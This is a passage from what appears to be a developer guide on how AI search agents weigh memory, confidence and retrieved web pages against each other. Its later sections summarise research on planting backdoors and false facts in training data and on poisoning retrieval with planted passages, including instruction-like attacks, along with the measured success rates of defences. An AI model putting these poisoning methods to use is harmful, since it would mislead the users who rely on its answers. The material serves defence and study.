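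Models also tend to be harder to correct on facts that change, which is the opposite of what a developer would want. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 5,689 questions for *DYNAMICQA* and sorted the facts behind them into unchanging, changing and disputed. They counted a fact as changing if people had edited its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and as disputed if Wikipedia's editors kept reversing one another's changes to it. Three small open models answered each question from memory and then with a passage. The table shows how often each model switched to the answer the passage supported.

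| Model | Unchanging facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61% | 45% | 60% |

Passages persuaded all three models most easily about facts that never change and least easily about facts that do. For Llama 2, how far a passage shifted the model's answers correlated at −0.27 with the number of edits and 0.10 with the subject's popularity. Augenstein, who worked on the study, calls changeability the strongest and most consistent sign that a model will resist a passage.

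The evidence is limited, however. A correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation. Without a passage, the models got only 7 to 13 percent of the changing and unchanging facts right, so the "memories" they kept when a passage contradicted them were mostly wrong guesses. Marjanović and colleagues also suspect the effect is weaker in larger models. Still, retrieving a current page may not be enough, so for facts that change often, it is worth testing whether the agent's final answer follows the page.

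### Repeated answers and token probabilities

A simple way to test a model's memory is to have it answer the same question from scratch several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The software then counts how many of the new answers match the original.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, with three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. They measured how well agreement predicted correctness using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. Agreement scored 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

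All three extra answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The extra answers come from the same weights, so they are closer to copies of one source than to independent sources. A model that learned only one version of a false story can repeat it in every answer.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding a date to a question often led a model to name a newer office-holder it had learned about but left out when the question had no date. An agent could ask itself "Who is the coach?" and "As of January 2026, who is the coach?" and search if the answers differ. Matching answers could still be outdated if the model learned only the old name.

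Researchers with access to the model's token probabilities can measure its uncertainty more directly. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This number can make a model look less certain than it is, because the probability is divided among different names for the same person, such as "Leo XIV", "Pope Leo" and "Robert Prevost".

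Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The software draws perhaps ten answers, has another model sort them by meaning, and estimates the probability p of each group. In its simplest form, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the groups. If all ten answers name Leo XIV, the entropy is 0. If the Leo group has a probability of 80 percent and the Francis group 20 percent, the entropy is 0.72. If the two groups are equally likely, it is 1.

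High entropy can be a sign of competing memories. It was higher in the model that Pham and colleagues trained on contradictory biographies than in the one they trained on consistent ones. The pattern is less clear for real facts. Marjanović and colleagues found that semantic entropy hardly differed between changing and unchanging facts, and that its correlation with how much a passage shifted Llama 2's answers was only 0.003. So a model that is unsure of its answer will not necessarily adopt what a retrieved passage says. Entropy may be better at predicting wrong answers, which that study did not test.

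Users can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so they can't calculate this version of semantic entropy for those models. They can still count how many answers fall into each group, but they have to pay for every extra answer.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute than asking for repeated answers, and it worked much better in the test by Meyer and colleagues. The confidence percentage the model gave with its answer scored 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet.

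These were trivia questions, though, and both models got more than 90 percent of them right. With only eight or nine errors per model, a few different mistakes could have changed the scores noticeably. When Meyer and colleagues rephrased the question or asked for the probability of being wrong instead of right, 4 to 9 percent of answers crossed an 80 percent confidence threshold in one direction or the other.

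Stated confidence looks less reliable in other tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence on average but was right only about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge an author's age from their writing. For five of them, stated confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

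A model's confidence is probably more informative for trivia than for unfamiliar tasks, because training gives it much more opportunity to learn which sorts of trivia it gets right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case of an unfamiliar task by having ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 87 open conjectures in mathematics. The model predicted success 62 percent of the time on average but succeeded 10 percent of the time. These predictions were about solving problems rather than recalling facts.

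A developer can partly correct for overconfidence by testing the model on a few hundred typical questions. If answers with a stated confidence of 98 percent are right 82 percent of the time, the agent should treat a stated 98 percent as 82 percent. This gives better values for the calculation, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 percent for nearly all its answers, so its confidence helps little in choosing which ones to look up.

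Models can also underrate their knowledge. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on past US inflation figures, share prices, interest rates and similar data. Most questions offered four possible values. In one version, each value appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right value 76 percent of the time when asked only for the value, but it chose an "I know" option only 38 percent of the time. It was right on 61 percent of the facts it had marked as unknown, compared with about 27 percent for random guessing.

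An agent that searched whenever it reported not knowing would therefore make many unnecessary searches. This is usually a smaller problem than overconfidence, since it wastes a little time and money but doesn't leave wrong answers unchecked.

### Changes after the cutoff

A model can recognise from memory the kinds of fact that might have changed since its cutoff, but it can't tell whether a particular fact has. Its stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers all come from weights that later events don't alter, so they will be the same whether or not the pope resigned yesterday.

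If a model has no memory of a recent event, that is no evidence that the event didn't happen. Suppose a user mentions a major event from ten years ago, and the model would remember such an event 95 percent of the time. If the event happened, there is only a 5 percent chance that the model has no memory of it, so having no memory is a good reason for doubt. But if the user says the event happened last week, the model would have no memory of it whether or not it happened.

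Chatbots got this wrong on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026) reports that when the magazine's journalists asked about the attack that morning, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Claude also denied it at first, saying it had no record of this as of its January 2025 cutoff, but then it searched, found ten news sources and summarized the events correctly.

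Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied that Maduro had been captured. It told the user that he was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). Dirga (2026) reported in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* that many widely shared images of the arrest were indeed fake, although the arrest was real. Fake pictures tend to appear after real events as well as invented ones, so finding them doesn't show that an event was invented.

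ChatGPT probably answered incorrectly because it decided not to search. Its September 2024 cutoff doesn't fully explain the error, since it searched and answered correctly when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question two days later. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time.

Outdated advice can be harder to spot than a model's denial that a reported event happened. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's knowledge ends, describes a model that based health guidance on old thresholds, which were less protective than the current ones, without indicating that the guidance might have changed.

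An agent that knows its cutoff can at least be careful about later events, but the date a developer publishes is only approximate. A model also has no single cutoff for every kind of fact. Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qian and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on monthly economic data fell to chance for months after mid-2021, although it kept choosing "I know" options for months up to early 2023. *LLMLagBench*, which tests knowledge of news events, puts the same model's cutoff at about October 2023. Both results may be right, because thousands of pages report a major news event, while few mention the exchange rate in a particular month.

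*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The model's release date is a firmer limit, since its weights can't contain anything that happened later.

An agent also needs to know today's date, which its weights can't supply, so the developer should put it in the prompt. The date affects a model's answers about what it knows, but not the knowledge itself. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a date just before the event in question, the share of responses choosing "I already know the outcome" fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, while its accuracy hardly changed.

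### False text in the training data

A model can also recall something that was never true because someone planted it in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

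The number of planted documents needed to backdoor a model stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers, note that the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The planted documents made up as little as 0.00016 percent of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. So a developer can't assume that more training data will make a fixed number of bad documents harmless.

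However, the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish, which is very different from believing a false fact. No other text in the training data showed how to respond to the trigger, whereas a false claim about a famous person conflicts with many true ones. Planting a false fact about an obscure subject is probably easier, because there is less true text to outweigh it.

Alber and colleagues tested false facts more directly in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made medical misinformation 0.001 percent of a model's training data, and harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 percent. The model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the problem.

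Asking the model how sure it is may not help either, since the false claim is part of what it learned. Checking its answers against an outside source is more likely to work. Alber and colleagues compared the model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between, for example, drugs and diseases. This check caught about nine in ten of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. A search can also catch a planted claim if the pages it finds don't repeat it.

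### When to look something up

Searching costs time and money, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. An agent should search if

(accuracy after searching − accuracy now) × cost of an error > cost of searching.

The left side is the average harm that a search prevents. Both costs need to be in the same unit, such as cents. Suppose the agent is 95 percent likely to be right without searching, a search would raise this to 97 percent, and a search costs 0.5. The first two rows of the table show the result for a minor error and a serious one. The third row returns to the football coach, where the model now has only a 50 percent chance of giving the right name.

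| Accuracy now | Accuracy after searching | Cost of an error | Harm prevented | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 100 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 10 | 4.7 | Yes |

If an agent's accuracy is 0.95 from memory and 0.97 after searching, searching is worthwhile once the penalty for an error exceeds 25. The agent can therefore answer a pub-quiz question from memory but look up a drug dose, even if it is equally sure of both answers.

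"Accuracy after searching" means the accuracy of the agent's final answer, not of the pages it finds. The agent may retrieve the wrong page, misread the right one or ignore it. On PopQA, searching corrected 17 percent of GPT-3's answers but made 10 percent wrong that had been right, for a net gain of 7 points. For the best-known subjects, searching sometimes made GPT-3 less accurate. If searching lowers accuracy, the agent shouldn't search, no matter how serious an error would be.

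A developer can estimate the gain from search by running a sample of questions with and without it and checking the answers. The developer should do this separately for settled and recent facts, since an overall average hides the difference between them.

The rule also assumes that an error does the same harm whether or not the agent has searched. That may be false if someone has planted a harmful page, such as one that recommends malicious software. Suppose errors from memory do 100 units of harm on average and errors after a search do 200. If searching lowers the error rate from 5% to 3%, it raises the expected harm from 0.05 × 100 = 5 to 0.03 × 200 = 6. Searching would then do more harm than good, even if it took no time or money.

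### Searching too much and too little

Agents often search when searching can't help. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of these were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out something essential, such as which Georgia the user meant when asking for its capital. The right response was to say that the question had no definite answer or to ask for clarification.

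With access to search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. But the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from about 55 to 48 percent. Most of this fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which went from 61 to 28 percent. The other eight fell by only 2 or 3 points on average, so the typical drop was much smaller than the overall average.

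The extra cost of search was more consistent, and search doubled the average cost per correct response. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues calculated this by dividing each model's total costs by its number of correct responses, including correct refusals. Costs covered the text the model read and wrote, plus a fixed charge for each search.

When OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but it became less likely to decline to answer when it should have. An agent should therefore apply the lookup rule again before each new search, counting only the accuracy that search is likely to add. For o4-mini, that gain was close to zero by the seventh search. The tests used older models searching Wikipedia, so a newer agent on the open web may level off after fewer or more searches.

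The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture searched too little. CJR explains that most chatbots don't search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive. Companies use automated software to choose which questions need a search, and they don't disclose how it works. Perplexity said its software had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

The Maduro question was an easy case under the lookup rule. The model could not have remembered an event from that morning, the news was all over the web, and denying it could persuade users that they had been deceived. The model's confidence in its answer was the wrong guide because it would have been the same the day before the attack. A developer can avoid this failure by making the agent search whenever a question concerns something that may have happened or changed since the cutoff, however confident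 the model is. The agent will sometimes search unnecessarily, for instance when a user asks whether the Eiffel Tower is still in Paris, but an unnecessary search does much less harm than denying a real attack.

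## Judging a retrieved source, including one planted to mislead

An agent has to judge how far to trust each page it retrieves. People make the same judgment whenever someone tells them something, and *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes how they do it, distinguishing vigilance toward the source (whom to believe) from vigilance toward the content (what to believe). A contradiction is unbelievable whoever asserts it, and a valid proof is convincing even if a known liar wrote it down. Most statements are neither, so the hearer has to consider both the speaker and the claim.

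Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, as long as the trust isn't blind. Someone walking down a crowded street trusts strangers not to collide with them, but still watches where people are going, and watches more closely if somebody seems distracted or aggressive. Similarly, an agent can run a few quick checks on every page and more thorough ones when a check fails or a mistake would do serious harm.

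### Who publishes the page and what they stand to gain

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable source must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that it has the information and intends to share it. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. In their example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints in general, but deserves less trust about a print she wants to sell.

A drug's manufacturer is a good source for the maximum dose, because it ran the trials and would be in trouble if the leaflet were wrong, but it is a weaker source for the claim that its drug works better than a rival's, because it profits if people believe that. A statement against the publisher's interest deserves extra weight. For example, a company loses money when it announces a recall of its heaters, so it is unlikely to have made the recall up.

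Working this out for every topic takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and rated how trustworthy each person was. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings given with no time limit. Language models seem to use publishers' names as a similar shortcut.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and nothing in them showed which was right. For 7,440 pairs, the researchers measured how far a model's answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different kinds of source. They invented the sources too, so the models could have no prior information about any individual source.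 Examples include a newspaper, the *Herald* of a fictional town, and a social media user, @GrantedMortal7505.

Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models picked one of the two answers even when they were allowed to say the question couldn't be answered.

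Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible when asked directly but favoured the other when the two conflicted.

Ranking sources by type is a sensible starting point, but it is a poor guide to who knows most about a given subject. In a 1951 experiment mentioned by Schuster and colleagues, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Models also take some account of the subject. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues showed 12 models items with the same content but different source labels and asked which was better. A paper labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons on health, but only 19 percent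 on computer vision.

Khan and colleagues also tested models on real news. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, so that a right-leaning article appeared under a left-leaning outlet's name, the models' choices shifted noticeably with the names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

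A preference for certain outlets can be reasonable, because some are more accurate than others, and this experiment had no answer key. It becomes a fault when an agent gives the outlet's name more weight than better evidence on the page. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that ran their own web searches. The 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model, which couldn't see which site each search result came from, judged which of the user's requirements the result met.

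The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a site the agent favoured and the better one from a site it disfavoured, the agent typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2 percent of the time. When it had no clear preference about either site, it did so 19 percent of the time.

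When Song and colleagues hid the sites' names and addresses, the preference shrank but did not disappear, so some of that gap may reflect real differences between the items that the judge missed. But the address alone also affected the choice. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often with a favoured shop's address than with a disfavoured shop's.

Models may learn such preferences because a name is often a useful clue. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops, and put one shop's name on the better product 80 percent of the time. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time even when the products were equally good. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes relied on the shop's name instead, reasoning that a favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings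 weakened the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested.

An agent should therefore look up a missing fact instead of guessing it from the publisher's reputation. It may also help to tell the agent what to consider as well as what to ignore. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first, it chose the cheapest seller 70 percent of the time, up from 48 percent. A developer could have an agent write down what a publisher is in a position to know and what it would gain from being believed. Neither study tried this, so it would need testing.

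Finally, the agent must check that the page comes from the publisher it names. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when shown the service's name, but only 53 percent when shown the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this uneven recognition by imitating a trusted name. Software can compare a page's web address with a list of publishers' real addresses, which is safer than relying on the name in the text.

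### Date and first-hand knowledge

A page can't report what happened after it was written, so a profile from 2023 is no evidence about whether a football coach lost the job in 2024. Facts go out of date on a page just as they do in memory. If coaches keep their jobs for two years on average, a three-year-old page that was right when it appeared has a 22 percent chance of still being right. A retrieved page can therefore easily be more out of date than the model.

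The agent should consider the age of the information, which may differ from the date at the top of the page. Sites republish old articles under new dates, and some page footers update the year automatically. The latest events mentioned in the text are often a better guide. If a page claims to correct older reports, the agent should look for the correction elsewhere before relying on it, because anyone can write that earlier reports were wrong.

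A first-hand source is one whose author witnessed the event, made the decision or collected the data. Every retelling adds a chance of error. If each one preserves a detail 95 percent of the time, the detail has about an 81 percent chance of being right after four retellings. So an agent that finds a blog post about a court ruling should open the ruling itself. It should also open the pages that another AI tool cites, since Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news.

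The source with first-hand knowledge often has the most to gain from lying. A manufacturer knows better than anyone how many of its heaters have caught fire, and has the strongest reason to understate the number. A safety regulator has less direct knowledge of the fires but less reason to hide them. For a question like this, the agent should consult both and report any difference between them.

Some websites only look like first-hand sources. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026), a ProPublica journalist describes how a real registered company's fictional website, along with unreliable answers from a search engine, made him think he had missed something major in a story he was finishing. The company was supposedly a multinational oil storage business, but its phone numbers also appeared online for a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas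 and an obstetrics practice. Its registration was genuine, but that shows only that someone had filed the paperwork. Looking up a phone number or street address on unrelated pages is a better test, because a forger rarely controls those pages too.

### Whether the content fits what is known

Sperber and colleagues describe three ways to respond when a statement contradicts something you believe. If the source is unreliable, as when a drunk in the street tells you there is a white elephant around the corner, you can dismiss the statement. If the source has authority and you don't hold your own belief very firmly, you can correct the belief. For example, you might think Gil is in his early twenties but accept that he is 29 when he tells you. If you are confident in both your belief and the source, you have to become less confident in one.

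Two statements can also clash indirectly. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you he is 22. One of these claims is almost certainly wrong because medical training takes so long, even though the definition of "doctor" doesn't exclude 22-year-olds.

Indirect checks are useful because they work even when an agent remembers nothing about the question itself. Suppose a page says that a bridge opened in 1931 and that its designer was born in 1915. An agent that has never heard of the bridge can still work out that the designer would have been at most 16 when it opened. The page therefore contains a mistake, though the agent can't tell from this check which date is wrong.

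Agreement with what the agent already knows is weaker evidence for a claim than conflict is against it. An invented claim can fit everything the agent knows, especially if it is about something unremarkable, such as the number of episodes in a television series. Passing this check should mostly stop the agent from doubting the page on grounds of plausibility, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true.

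Models don't always give much weight to the quality of evidence. Wan and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions from documents that disagreed and found that a document's relevance to the question mattered most. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, point out that the wording of those questions may have pushed models toward one answer. Their own study used neutral wording and covered 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, with about a thousand arguments written by people.

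Five models answered questions on all 107 debates, and four more on the ten that had most divided the first five. Each model answered with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for each side. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in every answer when given only arguments against it. When the researchers included one argument in its favour, the model opposed it in only 6.7 percent of answers. For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument shifted the model's stance by more than 50 percent on at least one issue.

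These are extreme cases. Across all 107 debates, the five models scored between 5 and 7 out of 100 for open-mindedness. But the score understates how easily one-sided material moved them, because it gives the most weight to balanced arguments, which give the least reason to change one's mind. Occasionally an argument backfired. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more likely to support a TikTok ban after reading arguments against it.

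Changing one's stance on a contested issue can be reasonable. Sperber and colleagues think that arguments exist partly to persuade people who don't trust the speaker, since listeners can assess the reasons for themselves. But *MILLSTONE* measured how far the models' stances shifted, and these debates have no answer key to show whether they shifted for good reasons. The reasons in the single argument may have changed Llama 3.1 405B's stance, or the model may already have leaned toward the law, so that a prompt was enough to return it to its earlier stance.

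### How many origins stand behind the pages that agree

Pages that copy one another add little evidence, so an agent should count origins instead of pages. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models do this. They paired an answer from a government agency, the type of source models trusted most, with a conflicting answer from social media, the type models trusted least. They then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table shows how far each change shifted the models, on average, toward the social media answer, compared with a baseline of one table from one user.

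| Support for the social media answer | Users behind it | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 30.0 |
| One table naming two users | 2 | 6.2 |

A second user posting the same table adds evidence if the two users are independent. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it affected the models almost as much. Putting a second user's name above a single table had very little effect, so the models were mainly responding to seeing the same text twice. When the table appeared twice, whether from one user or two, every model preferred the social media answer to the government's.

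People similarly rate a statement as more accurate when they read it a second time, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Telling the models not to let repetition influence them reduced its effect on them, but usually not enough to restore their original preference for the government source. Further training of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, removed nearly four fifths of the effect. All these models answered without reasoning first, so an agent that reasons before answering may do better.

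A developer can also reduce repetition before the model reads anything, by using software to merge identical passages and list their sources above the remaining copy. Since models gave a second listed source so little weight in that format, the software should also report how many of the sources appear to be independent. This is harder on the real web than in the experiment, because copies are often reworded and rarely labeled as copies.

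Suppose an agent looks up why a company recalled a heater and finds eight pages that give a faulty switch as the reason. Five are news sites that credit the same agency report. Two are shops that quote the manufacturer's press release. The last is a notice from the safety regulator, which ran its own tests. The eight pages therefore have at most three original sources. If the agency also took its explanation from the press release, there are only two, and the regulator's notice adds the most to what the manufacturer has said.

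If pages don't name their sources, the agent can look for signs that they share one, such as identical quotations, the same unusual mistake, the same photograph, common ownership or publication within minutes of each other. None of these is conclusive, since two reporters at the same press conference may quote the same sentence. If the agent can't tell whether the pages share a source, it should check whether its answer would change if all the doubtful pages counted as one. If it would, the agent needs another source.

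### Planted pages and networks of sites

An attacker who knows which checks an agent makes can prepare pages to pass them. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week. The researchers had much less success with other topics.

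An attacker can probably mislead an agent easily by inventing a concept, because no legitimate page discusses it and no model has learned about it. Every page the agent finds may then agree. The agent should therefore be suspicious if all the pages about a supposedly established idea appeared in the same week, or if none of them cites anything older.

A published correction doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about that material. An agent that finds a claim surprising should search specifically for corrections, since a search worded like the claim may return mostly pages that repeat it.

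Some operators work on a much larger scale. The Pravda network (unrelated to the newspaper in the 1951 experiment) is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Several of its pages may turn up in the same search, where repetition makes them more persuasive to a model. Developers may also collect the pages as training data, so that the model learns the claims and recalls them later without searching.

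If a retrieved page and the agent's memory of a claim both come from the same operator, a match between them should not reassure the agent. When a claim serves an obvious political or commercial interest, the agent should look for a source that could have learned the facts without relying on that operator's network, such as a reporter at the scene or an official record.

It is uncertain how well this works against current chatbots. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, as evidence that repeated disinformation affects models. But when NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots in 2026 on falsehoods spread by states, the chatbots mostly debunked them. Famous falsehoods like these have usually been fact-checked, and chatbots can find the fact-checks or may have learned them in training, but a new claim about an obscure subject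 has no fact-checks to find or learn.

### What a single planted page can do

Researchers have studied planted passages under more controlled conditions, using a fixed collection of documents instead of the open web. PoisonedRAG, an early example, showed that planted passages could steer a model toward a wrong answer the attacker chose. One version of the attack planted five passages per question, and another planted only one. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared the single-passage version with four other attacks, including one it introduced.

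The experiment used 300 questions from three standard collections and kept only those the system answered correctly from untampered documents. It added one planted passage for each question, and the search system gave the model the five passages that best matched the question. The attacker's answer appeared in 25 to 99 percent of replies, depending on the model, the attack and the collection. The highest figures, for GPT-5.2, came from an attack that works more like an instruction to the model than a false statement.

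Newer models were not reliably safer. Averaged over the three collections, the most effective attack succeeded 52 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 79 percent on GPT-5.5, though it was a different attack for each model. The least effective attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded only 38 percent of the time, so a developer who tests an agent against one kind of planted page could badly misjudge how it would handle another.

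The success rates may be somewhat too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. An attacker on the open web also has to get the page into the search results, where it competes with far more documents. On the other hand, someone who runs many sites could plant more than one page in five.

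The researchers then tried five published defences on six of the models. The table gives success rates for four of them, averaged across all five attacks and all three collections.

| Model | No defence | Sceptical instructions | Filtering suspicious passages | Comparing passages with memory | Answering separately, then combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 20% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
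| GPT-5 mini | 69% | 21% | 53% | 58% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46% | 17% | 33% | 43% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 70% | 58% | 55% | 23% |

The fifth defence, rewording the query before the search, hardly helped. Sceptical instructions worked well for three of these models but did almost nothing for Mistral 7B, the oldest and smallest. Asking the model to reconcile the passages with its own knowledge was the best defence for GPT-5.2 and one of the worst for DeepSeek. This defence also depends on the model having relevant knowledge, so it offers little protection for questions about recent events, which are often the reason for searching. If a network of sites has planted the same claim in the training data, comparing passages with memory could even lead the model to trust the planted page.

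Answering separately was the most consistent defence. With it, the wrong answer got through about a quarter of the time or less, on average, for all six models. But an agent that refused every question would let no wrong answers through, so a developer also has to measure how many correct answers each defence loses.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence against planted passages. Normally a model reads all the retrieved passages together, so a planted one can affect how it interprets the others. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group. To combine the answers, the software has to recognise different wordings of the same answer, such as "Mount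 Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest", and count them together.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages about who designed a bridge, and an attacker has planted three of them, all naming the same wrong person. The agent answers from each passage alone. If a passage doesn't name a designer, the agent replies "not stated", which doesn't count as a vote. The result depends on how many of the other seven passages name the real designer.

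| Honest passages naming the real designer | Votes for the real designer | Votes for the planted name | Not stated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Right |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Tie |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Wrong |

In the last row, the agent reads every passage correctly and most of the passages are honest, but it gets the wrong answer. Five of the honest passages are about the bridge's length, traffic or repairs and don't say who designed it. The attacker's three passages outvote the two honest ones that do. This is most likely to happen with obscure facts, because few pages mention them.

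Planted passages also take up places that genuine ones would have filled. Suppose that before the attack, five of the ten passages named the real designer and none named anyone else. If three planted passages push out three of those five, the right answer loses by three votes to two. To be sure of winning against three planted passages, the right answer needs at least seven votes beforehand, because it could lose three and must still have more than three left. In general, if there are no other wrong answers, it needs more than 2k votes to be safe against k planted passages. This kind of reasoning makes it possible to certify an answer as robust, meaning to prove that no attack up to a given size could change it.

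An agent can avoid the wrong answer in the last row by requiring a minimum number of votes. If it expects no more than three planted passages, it can set the minimum at four. Neither name then qualifies, and the agent can search again or decline to answer. But it will also reject a correct answer that only two or three genuine pages give, even when nobody has planted anything.

Voting works badly for questions that need facts from two documents. To find out whether the designer of a bridge was older than the designer of a station, the agent may need one passage about each. No genuine passage can settle the question alone, but a planted one can contain a complete answer. The results from Zhurekbay and colleagues fit this explanation. With this defence, 30 percent of attacks still succeeded on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need more than one document, compared with 15 and 11 percent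 on the other two collections.

The agent could answer from pairs of passages instead, but that gives each planted passage more influence. If the software divides the ten passages into five pairs at random, the three planted ones have a two-in-three chance of landing in different pairs. If one planted passage is enough to determine a pair's answer, the attacker then has three of the five votes.

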